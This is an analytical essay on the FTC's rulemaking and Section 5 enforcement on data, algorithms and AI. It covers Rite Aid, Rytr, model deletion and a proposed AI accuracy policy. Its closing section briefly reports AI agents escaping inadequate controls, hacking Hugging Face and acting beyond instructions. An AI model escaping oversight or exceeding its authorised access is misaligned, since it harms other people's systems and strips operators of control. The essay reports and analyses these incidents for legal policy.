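Rich's last objection was that the rule would leave the hardest political questions open. The FTC could not give individuals a new right to sue, and a rule would not cover the nonprofits and telecommunications services that the FTC Act excludes. The 1980 law also barred the FTC from using its unfairness authority to revive its old children's advertising proposal or start a very similar one.

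She was more cautious about preemption, or overriding state laws. She wrote that the FTC could in theory attempt it, but that this would probably bring more lawsuits. The agency could instead set a minimum standard and let states go further, as it had in its consumer credit rule, which a court upheld in 1985. Businesses that wanted one national standard would have gained little from a minimum standard.

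### What happened to the rules

Rich wrote in her post that Magnuson-Moss would be hardest to use for complex or controversial rules and more useful for straightforward ones. She did not predict the result of any particular proceeding. The table shows when the FTC published each step of five rulemakings.

| Subject | Advance notice | Proposed rule | Final rule | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
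| Impersonation of government agencies and businesses | December 2021 | October 2022 | March 2024 | In force |
| Fake reviews and testimonials | November 2022 | July 2023 | August 2024 | In force |
| Hidden fees | November 2022 | November 2023 | January 2025 | In force |
| Canceling subscriptions | October 2019 | April 2023 | November 2024 | A court struck it down in July 2025; the FTC started again in March 2026 |
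| Commercial surveillance | August 2022 | None | None | Inactive |

The impersonation rule best illustrates what Rich meant by a straightforward subject. The FTC had already won many cases against scammers who pretended to be from the government or a well-known company, so it had evidence that the practice was illegal and common. Even Phillips and Wilson voted to begin the rulemaking, which the agency finished in a little over two years.

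The rules on reviews and fees took about as long, which supports Walters's view that a commission that wants a rule can finish it in far less than six years. But the FTC "substantially narrowed" the fees rule along the way, as Gordon, Prapaisilp and McKennie note in *Welcome to the New Federal Trade Commission!*. In February 2023, in *Is the FTC a “Regulator”?*, Rich described a plan that might cover many industries and even ban some kinds of fees. The final version covers only tickets for live events and short-term lodging, such as hotels.

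The FTC spent five years on its subscription rule, which would have required companies to make canceling as easy as signing up. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the entire rule in July 2025 because the agency had missed one step, the preliminary cost-benefit analysis, according to AGG's *FTC Negative Option Rulemaking Resumes in 2026* (2026). The statute requires that analysis only for rules with larger economic effects, and the FTC had first estimated that this one was too small to need it. The decision brought back a 1973 rule that covers only plans such as product-of-the-month clubs.

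Walters had called the 1980 additions to the procedure marginal and noted that courts cannot review the contents of a preliminary analysis. A court can still reject a rule if the FTC never wrote that analysis. The case supports Rich's warning that the 2021 changes left the main legal risks in place.

A simpler procedure does not necessarily save an ambitious rule, however. Courts also struck down the FTC's rules on car dealers and on noncompete clauses, which stop workers from joining a rival, though the FTC had issued both without using Magnuson-Moss. It finished the noncompete rule only 16 months after proposing it, but a Texas judge blocked the rule nationwide two weeks before it was due to take effect.

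### The end of the surveillance proceeding

The FTC never published a proposed surveillance rule, though it seems to have come close under Khan. Two people familiar with its plans expected a proposal within months, according to The Record's *FTC commercial surveillance rules could arrive within months, sources say*. They said it would emphasize data security and data minimization, the idea that companies should collect only what they need and delete it afterward. It would also cover companies' responsibility for decisions made by algorithms. The plan was still broad, but narrower than the 95 questions.

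The proceeding had not moved past the first step when Khan's term as chair ended in January 2025. The FTC's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025) still listed a "potential" rule that spring, but its *Regulatory Agenda* (2026), from August 2026, does not mention it. That list covers only rules likely to affect small businesses, so the omission did not formally end the proceeding, and the FTC does not appear to have published a notice ending it. But the agency has almost certainly abandoned the rule for now.

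This result fits what Rich said about broad rules but does not prove her explanation right. The FTC never got far enough to have to show prevalence, hold hearings or defend the rule in court. Preparing for those steps may have slowed it down, but Khan's majority was also finishing several other rules, and it ran out of time when the presidency changed hands. Rich had expected faster progress, writing in February 2023 that the FTC would probably "forge ahead aggressively".

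The new leadership did not want to continue. Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that winning cases in court did more for consumers than spending years writing and defending a rule, according to Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026* (2026). The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities (2026)* (2026) criticizes the "overactive rulemaking" of the Biden years and promises only narrow rules where they are necessary. But the agency has not abandoned Magnuson-Moss entirely, since it restarted the subscription rulemaking and drafted an advance notice on rental housing fees.

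Mufarrige, who runs Rich's old bureau, told a privacy conference in January 2026 that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the FTC's rulemaking plans, according to Coyer (2026), in *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking*. A later commission could reverse this policy choice. Unless one does, the FTC's general power over AI depends on what it can prove against individual companies under Section 5.

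## Section 5 applied to data, algorithms and AI, 2023 to 2026

In her March 2023 testimony, Rich said such cases are often hard to prove when they concern personal data, because courts and the FTC developed Section 5 around ordinary sales, in which someone pays for a sweater or a tractor part and gets something worse than the seller promised. This makes it hard to show that a misleading claim or omission about data was material. Rich said people buying a sweater think about how it looks and fits, even if they care about privacy in general. A retailer that secretly sold its customer list could argue that its customers would have bought the sweater anyway.

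Unfairness requires substantial injury, regardless of what the customer was thinking about. Rich asked whether harm to someone's feelings or reputation was enough, whether the mere release of data counted, and how sensitive the data would have to be. She also cited *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that requires people who sue over privacy to show concrete harm, not just a risk of it. That decision governs private lawsuits, and the FTC can still act against a practice that is only likely to cause injury. But it suggests that judges may be skeptical of privacy harms that nobody has yet suffered.

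Rich also called Section 5 "almost wholly reactive", since a company may not learn that the FTC objects to its use of data until the agency investigates it. Like the deletion right she had doubts about, a duty to audit data practices and have executives vouch for the results is hard to derive from Section 5, because a company can skip audits without misleading or injuring anyone. She also listed as gaps the exemptions for nonprofits and common carriers, such as phone companies when they carry calls, and the shortage of court rulings on privacy cases, nearly all of which settle.

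Rich still credited Section 5 with "substantial flexibility". The FTC had used it against a range of problems that Congress could hardly have listed in advance, including spyware in people's homes, leaks of medical information and a data breach at Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs.

Rich was talking about privacy. She does not appear to have made any public statement about AI from 2023 to 2026, so applying her argument to AI is an inference. Her closest link to the subject is the FTC's 2016 report on big data, which she oversaw, according to the Regulatory Transparency Project's biography, *Jessica Rich*. In it, the FTC told companies to use representative data, account for bias in their models and make sure that their predictions were accurate, according to the National Law Review's *The Federal Trade Commission and Artificial Intelligence*.

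### Rite Aid and the need for injury

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, ignored much of that advice. It used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to identify possible shoplifters without checking the technology for accuracy or bias, according to *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023) by EPIC, a privacy research and advocacy group. The FTC alleged in *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023) that the system falsely flagged shoppers, particularly women and people of color. Employees followed customers, searched them, wrongly accused them of stealing and called the police, according to Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023).

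These facts fit the unfairness test well. A woman collecting a prescription lost access to her medicine when she was ordered to leave. She could not reasonably have avoided this if she did not know that the store was scanning her face, and the false match helped nobody. The FTC did not have to show what she was thinking when she chose the store.

The case would have been much harder if the system had recognized everyone correctly, or if Rite Aid had stored millions of faces but never stopped anyone. The FTC would then have had to argue that the surveillance itself was a substantial injury. EPIC also noted that Rite Aid used the technology disproportionately in neighborhoods where white people were not the largest group. Section 5 does not ban discrimination as such, but the errors had consequences the FTC could describe without relying on discrimination alone.

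The settlement came in December 2023, about three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system. It banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required a monitoring program if the company later resumed certain uses. These requirements did not apply to other retailers. The FTC had published a non-binding policy statement on biometric data that May, and Mayer Brown thought the unfairness claims followed it. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* reported that the FTC also accused Rite Aid of violating an earlier settlement. Against a company without an earlier settlement, the FTC would have had only the Section 5 claim.

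### DoNotPay, Rytr and claims about AI

The FTC's task is easier when a company makes false claims about an AI product. In September 2024 it announced five AI cases at once, including one against DoNotPay, which sold an "AI Lawyer". The company said the service could substitute for a human lawyer and would "replace the $200-billion-dollar legal industry with artificial intelligence", according to Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position On Unfairness*. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay lacked adequate evidence for these claims.

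Materiality is rarely a problem in such a case because customers pay for the ability that the company advertises. The FTC can ask what evidence the company had for its advertisement without deciding how accurate legal software should be. Rich's sweater problem would return if such a company secretly used its customers' legal documents to train a model, since they might have signed up anyway.

Three of the other cases concerned sellers who promised that AI tools would help customers earn passive income from online stores. The FTC said it was not trying to regulate AI itself, a power Congress had not given it, according to Duane Morris' *FTC Cracks Down on Allegedly Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Schemes* (2024).

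The fifth case, against Rytr, came closer to doing so. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could draft consumer reviews, among other things. The FTC alleged that the company had given users the "means and instrumentalities", or tools, to deceive people, and that offering the review service was also unfair. Kelley Drye found the complaint unusual because the FTC normally makes a tools claim alongside a claim of actual deception. The firm would have expected an allegation that Rytr's users had posted false reviews. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any AI service that generates reviews.

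Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, joined by his fellow Republican Melissa Holyoak. He wrote that, by the same logic, the FTC could ban Microsoft Word because someone might use it to write a fake review. The comparison is imperfect because Rytr, unlike Word, composes the reviews and could produce large numbers of them without regard for accuracy. But the FTC had not shown that anyone published a review written by Rytr. Ferguson also wrote that Congress had not given the agency power to regulate AI and that "we should not bend the law to get at AI".

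In December 2025, under Chairman Ferguson, the FTC set the order aside. It said that the service had honest uses, such as writing a first draft for a customer to edit, and that the complaint did not show Rytr knew or had reason to know users were breaking the law. On unfairness, it said the complaint had not shown that consumers were likely to be injured or that any harm outweighed the benefits. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* sets out this reasoning and adds another ground, that the order burdened AI innovation contrary to President Trump's AI policy. A later commission may not share that policy, but it would still have to answer the objections about knowledge and injury.

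Rytr also shows a weakness of settlements that Rich did not mention. One commission adopted a legal theory and the next rejected it, and no judge decided who was right. Developers therefore still do not know for certain when they are responsible for what their users do. *The FTC Enters New Chapter in its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Krawiec, Kelly and Cooper, 2026) concluded that the FTC would do less about what AI products can do but keep pursuing false claims about them. It also warned companies that they could face penalties for publishing fake reviews. This approach puts responsibility on the people who deceive shoppers, although they may be much harder to find than the company that sold them the tool.

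### Model deletion

Rite Aid also had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from the facial images, and tell its vendors to do the same, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Its Focus on AI, FTC Punishes Rite Aid*. The FTC uses model deletion because a company that deleted only the original data could keep most of that data's value in the trained model. IAPP's *Consumer protection in the age of AI* explains that a trained model retains information from its data, and that there is no well-established way to prove that the information has been removed.

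Mintz's *The FTC Is Lurking* traces model deletion to 2019, when the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, to delete algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. In 2021 the FTC required the same of Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. It then used model deletion to enforce the children's privacy law against Kurbo, a weight-loss app, and Edmodo, an education company. Slaughter, the Democratic commissioner, argued that the FTC could require model deletion under its power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law".

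The AMG Capital ruling does not directly prohibit model deletion because it concerned only payments under Section 13(b). The FTC finalized the Everalbum settlement about two weeks after the ruling. But a company could argue that the Court's reasoning also covers models because a model, like past profits, is something it gained from earlier conduct. The remedy is also called "algorithmic disgorgement", which makes that comparison easy. The FTC could reply that a company that keeps using the model is still exploiting the data, so deletion stops present conduct, as an injunction should.

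This reply is convincing if the company built the model entirely from unlawful data. But the Everalbum order covered models developed "in whole or in part" from such data. If only a tenth of the photos used to train a model were unlawful, a judge might decide that destroying the whole model went further than necessary to stop the violation. The risk from AMG Capital is probably greatest in lawsuits that rely on Section 13(b) alone, and smaller when the FTC issues an administrative order or enforces a more specific law. No court appears to have decided the question.

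### Whether existing law is enough

Others are more confident than Rich that existing law is adequate for the harms of new technology. In September 2026 Khan called for officials to use it against AI companies that sell "dangerous, unvetted products", according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). *How Existing Laws Apply to AI Chatbots for Kids and Teens* (2025), a guide that EPIC published with former enforcers in November 2025, makes a similar case and states that "there is no AI exemption in the law". Its contributors include Samuel Levine, who ran Rich's old bureau under Khan.

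They have a good argument where the injury is serious. If a company advertised a chatbot as a safe companion for 13-year-olds and it encouraged some of them to hurt themselves, the FTC could argue that the safety claim was deceptive and that releasing the product was unfair. The FTC would not have to argue over whether the injury was real, as it usually does in privacy cases, but it would have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury or was likely to cause it.

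But the EPIC guide also covers the federal children's privacy law, state privacy laws and state measures on AI therapy and companion chatbots. Several of these contain the kind of specific duties that Rich said Section 5 lacks. The guide therefore supports the claim that AI companies already have laws to obey, but not the claim that Section 5 would be enough by itself. Khan's FTC also wanted new legislation. Her consumer protection chief said in Law360's *FTC Won't Repeat Privacy 'Mistake' With AI, Bureau Chief Says* that the agency was ready to press Congress for limits on how companies use AI.

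Ferguson takes a narrower view of the FTC's job. He told the Senate in April 2026 that the agency would pursue fraud, misrepresentation and harm to children involving AI but would not act as a "general AI regulator" unless Congress told it to. His view on privacy was close to Rich's. VanDruff and Cahill report that he called Section 5 "not the ideally suited tool" for the modern data economy and urged Congress to keep working on a national privacy law. He was much less keen on detailed AI rules and described the European Union's AI Act as "a recipe for killing innovation".

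### The proposed statement on AI accuracy

Three months later, the FTC proposed a broad new use of its deception power. Trump had ordered it in December 2025 to explain how Section 5 applies when developers change a model's outputs because of state law, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC said a company may deceive consumers if it steers a system's outputs in ways they would not reasonably expect, even if it does so to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI Act. The company might avoid this by being open about the model's aims. The commission, by then only two members, voted 2–0 to seek comments until July 31.

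The theory is that companies market their AI systems as helpful, so people expect the most accurate answers, and an undisclosed aim misleads them. Materiality is less of an obstacle here than in Rich's sweater example because people choose chatbots partly for their accuracy. Identifying a false claim is harder. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to the FTC on AI Suppression* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and others already tell users that outputs may be wrong. Those warnings do not fully answer the FTC, since they cover mistakes and do not disclose a deliberate slant. If a company promised a politically neutral chatbot and secretly trained it to favor one party, that could be an ordinary deception case. But according to Fentonmiller's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), the proposal did not identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer.

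Three advocacy groups raised a more basic objection in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). They argued that a general chatbot has no neutral, unaltered version to measure against, because its developers have to choose how it responds. A single fact can be checked, as can a medical tool whose diagnoses have known answers. The groups argued that developers' choices about a chatbot's responses are speech protected by the First Amendment. They also thought the FTC had taken a political side by criticizing models that pursue "so-called 'equity'". The International Center for Law & Economics shared the free speech concern. It agreed with the FTC that conflicting state AI laws could hurt innovation, but doubted that the FTC Act overrides them.

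Civil rights and consumer groups objected for another reason. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organizations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the agency wrongly assumed that removing bias makes a system less accurate. The Rite Aid case supports this criticism, because fewer false matches for women and people of color would have made the company's system both fairer and more accurate. In other systems, a developer may have to give up some accuracy to treat groups more equally. The FTC might have a case if the developer hid that choice from customers paying for accuracy.

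The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Ferguson's warning in Rytr about bending the law to get at AI. Any majority can use the flexibility that Rich praised, including one that wants to influence what chatbots tell people. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. Policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* notes, so the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case.

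### Responsibility for AI agents

By autumn the FTC was more concerned with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as browsing websites and running software with little supervision. OpenAI's agents had escaped inadequate controls and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. At a Reuters event on September 25, Ferguson said that it was too early for new laws and that the FTC would enforce existing ones. He objected to describing agents as people because this could help companies avoid responsibility for harm they had caused. He said that when someone uses a tool, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan called this the administration's clearest message yet on liability for agents.

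Ferguson's comparison works well for a company that uses an agent in its own business. If a shop's agent falsely tells customers they can return their purchases, the shop has misled them, whether or not anyone there intended it. Rytr was different because the FTC tried to hold the company responsible for what its customers might do.

The comparison is less helpful when an agent does something that nobody told it to do, as in recent incidents. The FTC would probably have to argue that the company's failure to control the agent was unfair, much as it has argued against companies with poor data security. It would still need to show that consumers were injured or were likely to be, which would be easier if the agent exposed people's passwords than if it only disrupted a developer's test server. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited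 to agents because they may require intent.

On September 30 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). By mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan wrote that the inquiry also covered METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR is a nonprofit, so the FTC might be unable to sue it under Section 5, but METR's records could still be useful evidence.

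Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan took this to mean that companies would need detailed logs of who authorized an agent's task and what limits applied. Such logs are sensible, but Section 5 does not require them or the audits that Rich described. Leading AI developers made safety commitments at the White House that week, and the FTC could also try to enforce these by treating a broken commitment as deceptive. It would then have to show that the commitment was material to consumers, many of whom may never have heard of it. The FTC does not appear to have sued either company over the agent incidents by early December 2026.
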